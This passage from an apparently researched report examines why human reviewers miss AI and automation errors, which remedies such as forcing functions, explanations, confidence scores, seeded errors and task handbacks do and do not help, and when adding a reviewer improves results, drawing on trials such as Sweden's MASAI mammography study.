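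In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that people judged a case more accurately before seeing an AI's wrong verdict, but lost most of that advantage once they saw it. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements in three criminal cases. In the last case, the AI's verdict contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. When the first group then saw the verdict and had to confirm or modify their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the AI's verdict from the start.

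Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group chose the AI's verdict, while 32 hedged by choosing a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases produced the same pattern. About 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's verdicts, compared with 30% of the others.

The screen may have contributed to this, because it asked people to confirm or modify the AI's verdict rather than their own. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else. They did not test this approach, which would at least preserve the person's first answer but would be expensive if the person and the AI often disagreed.

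Forcing can also fail because people don't engage with it. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports a randomised trial in medicine, without AI, that found no support for such a tool. The tool seemed to improve people's reasoning when they thought aloud, but the researchers could not tell whether people in the trial had used it properly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That result is harder to attribute to a small sample.

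Results are also unclear for the plans that AI tools present before they start work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. According to the abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it did so only in comparison with the what-if question. No design reduced overreliance significantly compared with asking nothing.

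In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions question lowered the odds of an accurate review. They also report higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, the reverse of the raw results, so they may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the analysis would mean that the assumptions question raised the odds of an accurate review. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most errors. An employer who chose a design by asking staff which one helped could therefore pick the worse one.

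### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI's advice more persuasive, although designers hoped they would let people see when its reasoning was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with about 100 people using each design. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time.

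That average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. On the reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's, so poor explanations were not the only problem.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong AI suggestions also misled tutors and members of the public making decisions about tutoring. This happened whether the AI gave only a label, added its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that it got wrong, and members of the public on about 76%.

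An explanation can help if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

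The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which people found hard to solve themselves, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in large mazes, because following them took too much effort. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people used that version.

The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents instead of one cent. Beck's bonus for checking emissions figures made no clear difference, perhaps because it went only to the most accurate tenth of participants, which gave each person less reason to make any particular check.

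A maze is a favourable test of explanations, because anyone can see that a path goes through a wall. An AI's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain no such visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their explanations to expose every error. A real system can't do this reliably, since a system that could detect its own errors could usually correct them.

Language models can still give people something to check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources they could check, or inconsistencies they could notice, helped them tell the two apart. Lumbroso argues that an AI agent should therefore record what would have changed each important choice. For example, a coding agent might report that it kept the newer version of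 a file because the older one referred to a feature that no longer exists. A developer can look for that reference in the old file, but she can't check a report that only says the agent "resolved the conflict". Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with case studies from his own work and doesn't offer a controlled test.

### Stated confidence and graded alarms

A confidence score can help people decide which of an AI's answers to check. In the beer-review experiment, the AI got 8 of 50 reviews wrong, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone with time to check only 25 reviews would encounter 4 errors on average by picking at random, but 7 by picking the reviews with the lowest scores.

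She would also leave the eighth error unchecked, and a high confidence score would give her a reason to trust it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested a more refined use of confidence, presenting an argument for the other answer only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because they still had to find the mistakes the AI made with high confidence, which were hard to notice.

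Confidence scores help more when errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors without scores. With scores, she examines the low-confidence half of the cases closely and catches 80% of the errors there, but only 20% in the other half. If 7 of 8 errors are in the low-confidence half, she will catch 5.8 on average with scores, compared with 4.8 without them. If the errors are evenly divided, she will catch only 4 with scores. The model's raw scores in the review experiment matched its accuracy poorly, and the researchers had to correct them before displaying them. An organisation would need to repeat the correction whenever its cases changed.

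There is still little evidence that displaying confidence helps. In the review experiment, everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence, so the gain over working alone may have come from the answers rather than the confidence display. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve on an explanation alone. The uncertainty chart made pharmacists reject more good vials, and there was only weak evidence that it helped them catch bad ones.

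Alarms can also convey confidence by indicating how likely a signal is. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988, using colour or a spoken message, with people who had to follow a moving target while watching a second display for signals. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their burden.

In the earlier pharmacy example, software flagged 99 misfilled vials and 1,998 good ones. Suppose it gave a red alarm to 80 of the misfilled vials and 100 of the good ones, and an amber alarm to the rest.

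| Alarm | Misfilled vials | Good vials | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of alarm | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Red | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Amber | 19 | 1,898 | 1% |

Pharmacists would have good reason to take a red alarm seriously, but they might also stop looking at amber ones, which would let 19 misfilled vials through. The breast-screening readers may have reacted similarly when low scores apparently reassured them about healthy women. That reassurance was correct, but a low score on a real cancer could cause serious harm.

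### Seeded errors

Airport security uses seeded errors in a system called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, she learns that the threat was artificial and whether she found it. This measures her performance, gives her feedback that real bags rarely provide, and increases how often she sees threats.

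The last effect makes her criterion less strict. Suppose 10 of 10,000 real bags contain a threat and the screener's sensitivity (d') is 2. If she minimises her total errors and treats seeded threats like real ones, the signal detection formula gives these results.

| Bags with a threat, real or seeded | Real threats found, out of 10 | False alarms among 9,990 safe bags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no seeded threats) | 0.1 | 0 |
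| 2% | 1.7 | 16 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 179 |

The screener finds more threats only because she has become more willing to search bags, so she also searches more safe ones. An airport may accept 179 extra searches to find four or five more weapons, but a hospital might not want to recall many healthy patients for each extra cancer, particularly if follow-up tests carry risks. The formula also exaggerates how strict real screeners are, since many know that a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary search.

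Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a more concentrated version in 2007. People searched for rare targets without feedback, except during occasional short bursts when targets were common and feedback followed each answer. When targets became rare again, people kept the less strict criterion they had used in the bursts. Of the seven remedies mentioned earlier, only this one worked, but it also increased false alarms.

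A clinic could run bursts on old images at the start of a shift, which would avoid mixing false cases into patients' records. But the laboratory sessions were short, and the participants were not responsible for anyone's safety. A radiologist who knows that a burst is an exercise may return to her usual criterion as soon as she starts on real patients.

Seeding works best when reviewers can't tell the tests from real cases. If the images of inserted weapons have unusually sharp edges, or the library contains only a few hundred pictures, screeners can learn to recognise them. Their scores would then rise while their detection of real weapons stayed the same. This is hard to check because real weapons are so rare. Undercover testers can carry dummy weapons through a checkpoint, but not often enough to measure each screener precisely.

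The organisation must also ensure that seeded errors can't cause harm. Airport software removes the false threat after the screener responds, and Anthropic's vendor changed only the command text that its testers saw. A pharmacy that put wrong pills in a real vial would need a reliable way to get the vial back. Neely recommends that executives who rely on human oversight should seed errors, measure how many of them reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Measuring the catch rate would at least show when reviewers catch almost nothing, even if seeding didn't improve their performance.

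### Giving the task back for a while

An automated system can return its task to the person at intervals, which researchers call adaptive automation. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. The automation handled the engine displays.

All participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over the task. A control group kept the automation throughout. Both groups that used adaptive automation detected significantly more failures afterwards than before.

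This is a good result for ten minutes of manual work, and practice alone is unlikely to explain it, given the comparison with people who never got the task back. Handling the engine displays probably reminded participants what a failure looked like and broke their habit of ignoring that part of the screen. But the experiment followed them for only about 40 minutes afterwards, and the automation failed far more often than most real systems do. Someone who works with near-perfect automation may need repeated manual periods, and this experiment doesn't show how far apart they should be.

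Returning the task at the wrong moment could also cause an accident. A pilot suddenly given extra work during a landing may miss something more urgent, and two people can each think that the other, or the automation, is in control. Returning the task only to poor performers avoids some unnecessary work, but it requires a way to measure how well people monitor, such as seeded failures. Like rotation between jobs, returning the task suits separate cases better than long projects.

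### Monitoring the person who monitors

Systems with cameras can warn people who stop looking at the task. Many cars with partly automated driving now track the driver's eyes or head. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. Older systems only measured whether the driver was moving the steering wheel, which someone can do while reading a phone.

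In the Tempe crash, an alert set to sound after the driver looked away for 3 seconds would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver might still have prevented the crash. It would also have sounded earlier in the trip, and could have notified a supervisor before the car reached the pedestrian.

But drivers adapt to such warnings. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings and learned to respond before the warnings escalated. But the longer they used the system, the sooner they disengaged from driving again after the warnings stopped. The system measured attention by steering-wheel movements, so drivers might have found it harder to satisfy a camera-based system. The study was also small and had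 no group without warnings, so it can't show how inattentive the drivers would have been without them.

A camera is better at detecting when people look away than when they stop thinking about what they see. It would not have helped the students in Manzey's experiment who opened all the evidence and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Camera alerts are therefore most useful where the danger comes from looking away, as in driving, and least useful where people have to compare and interpret evidence. The camera also records people at work, which they may reasonably resent.

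### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it targets | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first, or an enforced delay | Accepting wrong advice without thinking | Mixed: a clear reduction with meal photographs, but no benefit in several other experiments | Time, and more rejection of good advice |
| Explanations | Accepting advice that is hard to check | Good in hard mazes where the explanation exposed the error, poor for most other explanations | Wrong advice can become more persuasive |
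| Stated confidence | Spending effort on the wrong cases | Limited, and dependent on scores that match the machine's accuracy | Confident mistakes get less scrutiny |
| Graded alarms | Ignoring alarms because most are false | Older laboratory evidence | People may ignore the lower grades |
| Seeded errors and bursts of frequent targets | Missing faults because they are rare | Good laboratory evidence for bursts, little on whether seeding helps people find real faults | More false alarms, and extra cases to review |
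| Returning the task at intervals | Missing failures after long periods of automation | One controlled experiment with a clear benefit, but over a short time | Extra work and risky handovers |
| Attention monitoring | Looking away | Warnings get a response, but people adapt to them | Loss of privacy, and nuisance alerts |

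## When does adding a human reviewer improve the result?

A human reviewer improves accuracy if they correct more of the machine's errors than they introduce by overturning its right answers. Improving accuracy gets harder as the machine gets better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy can still be worth having if they stop the most damaging errors, or if people need someone who can answer for a decision and change it.

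### The condition for a useful review

Suppose a machine gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share h of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the machine's right answers. After her review, the share of wrong results is

e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than e only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors she corrects in 10,000 cases | Right answers she could spoil | Highest f at which review still helps |
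|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 8,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 200 | 9,500 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 40 | 9,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 9,990 | 0.04% |

She can't simply choose a high h and a low f, because demanding less evidence before overturning the machine raises both.

*EduPanel* (2026) gives measured values for a similar task, in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings that researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If they had replaced every rating they disagreed with, and always corrected the wrong ones among them, their review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

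The same condition applies to AI reviewers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't significantly improve. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

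### When errors differ in cost

The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which can be badly misleading. In the pharmacy trial, pharmacists without AI help rejected about 81% of misfilled vials and 5.4% of correct ones. If a robot misfilled 100 of 100,000 vials, a pharmacist with those rates would catch 81 of the misfills and reject about 5,400 good vials, so wrong decisions would rise from 100 to about 5,400. But a rejected good vial usually needs only a second look, while a misfilled one could seriously harm a patient. Leaving aside the pharmacist's time, the review is worthwhile if a misfill is more than about 66 times as bad as a needless rejection.

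Let L be the loss from a machine error, K the loss from overturning a right answer, and c the cost of each review. Review is then worthwhile if

e × h × L > (1 − e) × f × K + c

A reviewer who otherwise loses money can be worth employing if she might prevent a single disaster. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. One would cost $1 million and the others $100 each. A reviewer corrects 40% of the small errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the right answers, and each of these new errors also costs $100. She corrects about 40 small errors and adds 99, for a net loss of about $5,900. If her time costs $2 per review, the total loss is about $26,000. She is still worth employing if she has more than about a 2.6% chance of stopping the $1 million error.

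An employer shouldn't assume that a reviewer has a good chance of catching an expensive error. Large errors can be easier to spot. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But an expensive error need not look unusual, and reviewers can let even obvious danger through. Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

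The number of cases matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that employers have to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate.

### What happens when people and AI work together

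The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They also did worse by this second comparison on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the average was positive (0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically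 significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better alone (0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates this with two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
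| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate (e) was 27% in both tasks, but people reduced it to 10% for birds and increased it to 31% for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the results, though they didn't test it directly.

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains statistically significant.

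AI agents did most of the work for the update, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The update also leaves out papers that haven't passed peer review, so it presumably contains few results from the newest models. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but that is a correlation across very different experiments.

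Combining a person's judgment with an AI's can only help when one is right and the other is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would therefore improve accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. A method that chose between the two answers by their stated confidence gained 0.4 points.

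### Professionals with stronger models

A better model may not lead to better work if people don't use what it offers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked on tasks that took about 26 minutes, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models' own answers graded.

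People without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks, and people with AI averaged 4.34. Working alone, the models scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. But people using AI scored around 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but scored lower than the strongest models would have alone.

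Merali suggests that people settled for a fixed level of quality. That is possible, but their average grade was below 5, and a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Many of those with the strongest models could apparently have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

The trial is limited evidence about review because participants did the tasks with a chatbot instead of checking finished work. Some may have asked the AI for help with only part of a task and never seen the answer that would have scored 6. Participants also finished about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models.

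### The same wrong mark with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether reviewers treat an error differently when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which made the suggested mark too harsh (the fair mark was 8), while the others saw one with a single correct answer, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The teachers then gave their own mark.

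| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or about 22%, when the mark was harsh, but made no clear difference when the mark was lenient. So the teachers did not defer to AI in general, and anyone who tested only lenient errors would have missed the effect.

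Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw a strict AI as competent. This is hard to accept because, in their own data, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, which further weakens the explanation.

The label also affected teachers' marks less than the suggested mark did. Even when the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, teachers' final marks were almost half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was, although the list showed what was correct. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining distance may reflect how these teachers normally grade. An organisation that estimates h by counting how often reviewers change an output would miss this problem, because a reviewer can change a wrong mark to another wrong mark.

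### Breast screening in Sweden

An organisation can use the machine to decide where reviewers should focus, rather than having them review everything in the same way. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, tested this approach. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

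The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on. They were instructed to do this at the end of their reading, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing.

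| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

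In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those without it, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, are the best check on what screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

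Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and finding those early may well help. Measuring that benefit would take longer than the trial's two years of follow-up.

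MASAI's results are compatible with the British pilot study, in which readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. The pilot deliberately included many of the AI's failures, while in ordinary screening the AI can cause some misses and still prevent more. The Swedish radiologists also saw the AI's marks later than the pilot's readers did, and gave the riskiest mammograms a second reading. MASAI changed all of this at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. It also used one AI system and 16 radiologists, and never tested AI without a radiologist.

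*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains elsewhere. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while the reading workload fell by a third. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

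### Letting the machine decide the easy cases

In Sweden a person still read every image. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examined when leaving people out would be better in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Participants in their online experiment judged whether statements were true, using a link to a Google search and an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. If the AI is 95% sure and its confidence matches its accuracy, anyone who follows it will be right 95% of the time. Participants who saw such confident estimates were right less often than if they had followed the AI, because they gave their own judgment too much weight.

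The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain statements to people. This was more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added almost nothing, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then used people's behavior with that model to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They projected that the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and experts might add more, as people did with the birds.

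Such a policy also means that nobody looks at the errors the AI makes with confidence. An organisation can limit this risk by having people check a random sample of the confident cases.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Even if a reviewer makes results slightly less accurate, an organisation may want a person involved so that someone is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two requirements for this. The system has to respond to people's reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A clerk who signs decisions she can't change meets neither requirement. The person who chose the system and set its limits might meet both without reviewing any individual case.

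People also need a way to contest decisions, which European law guarantees in some situations. Someone who has lost a benefit may have a document that wasn't in the software's data, and needs an official who can read it and reverse the decision. This new evidence gives the official an advantage over a reviewer who has only the data the software used. She also reviews cases where somebody has already found a reason to object, so e is probably higher.

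A related reason to add a human reviewer is that a person can consider circumstances nobody foresaw. Of the Greek teachers who had reservations about AI grading, three-quarters raised moral concerns, mainly that AI can't take into account individual circumstances such as illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back, a situation no marking scheme covers. A drawback of letting teachers use discretion is that two students with identical work may get different marks depending on what their teacher knows about them.

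Finally, every copy of a machine can make the same mistake. If 100 officials use their own judgment, their mistakes will differ, and some applicants will get a better decision by asking someone else. If all 100 use the same software, an applicant it misjudges may be refused everywhere.

Human reviewers can help here even if each of them is poor at catching errors. Suppose a fault affects 100 cases, and each reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

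1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

One report could then get all 100 cases corrected, which makes the review far more valuable than you'd expect from an h of 5%. This works only if the reviewers don't all miss the fault for the same reason, and if someone investigates the report. A second AI model could also serve as a reviewer, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors.

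None of these reasons requires a person to approve every case. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. In that time, they could have read 600 randomly chosen denials for ten minutes each. If 5% of all the denials were wrong, the sample would have contained about 30 wrong ones, enough to show Cigna that it had a problem and perhaps where. State laws might still have required a doctor to review each of the remaining denials.
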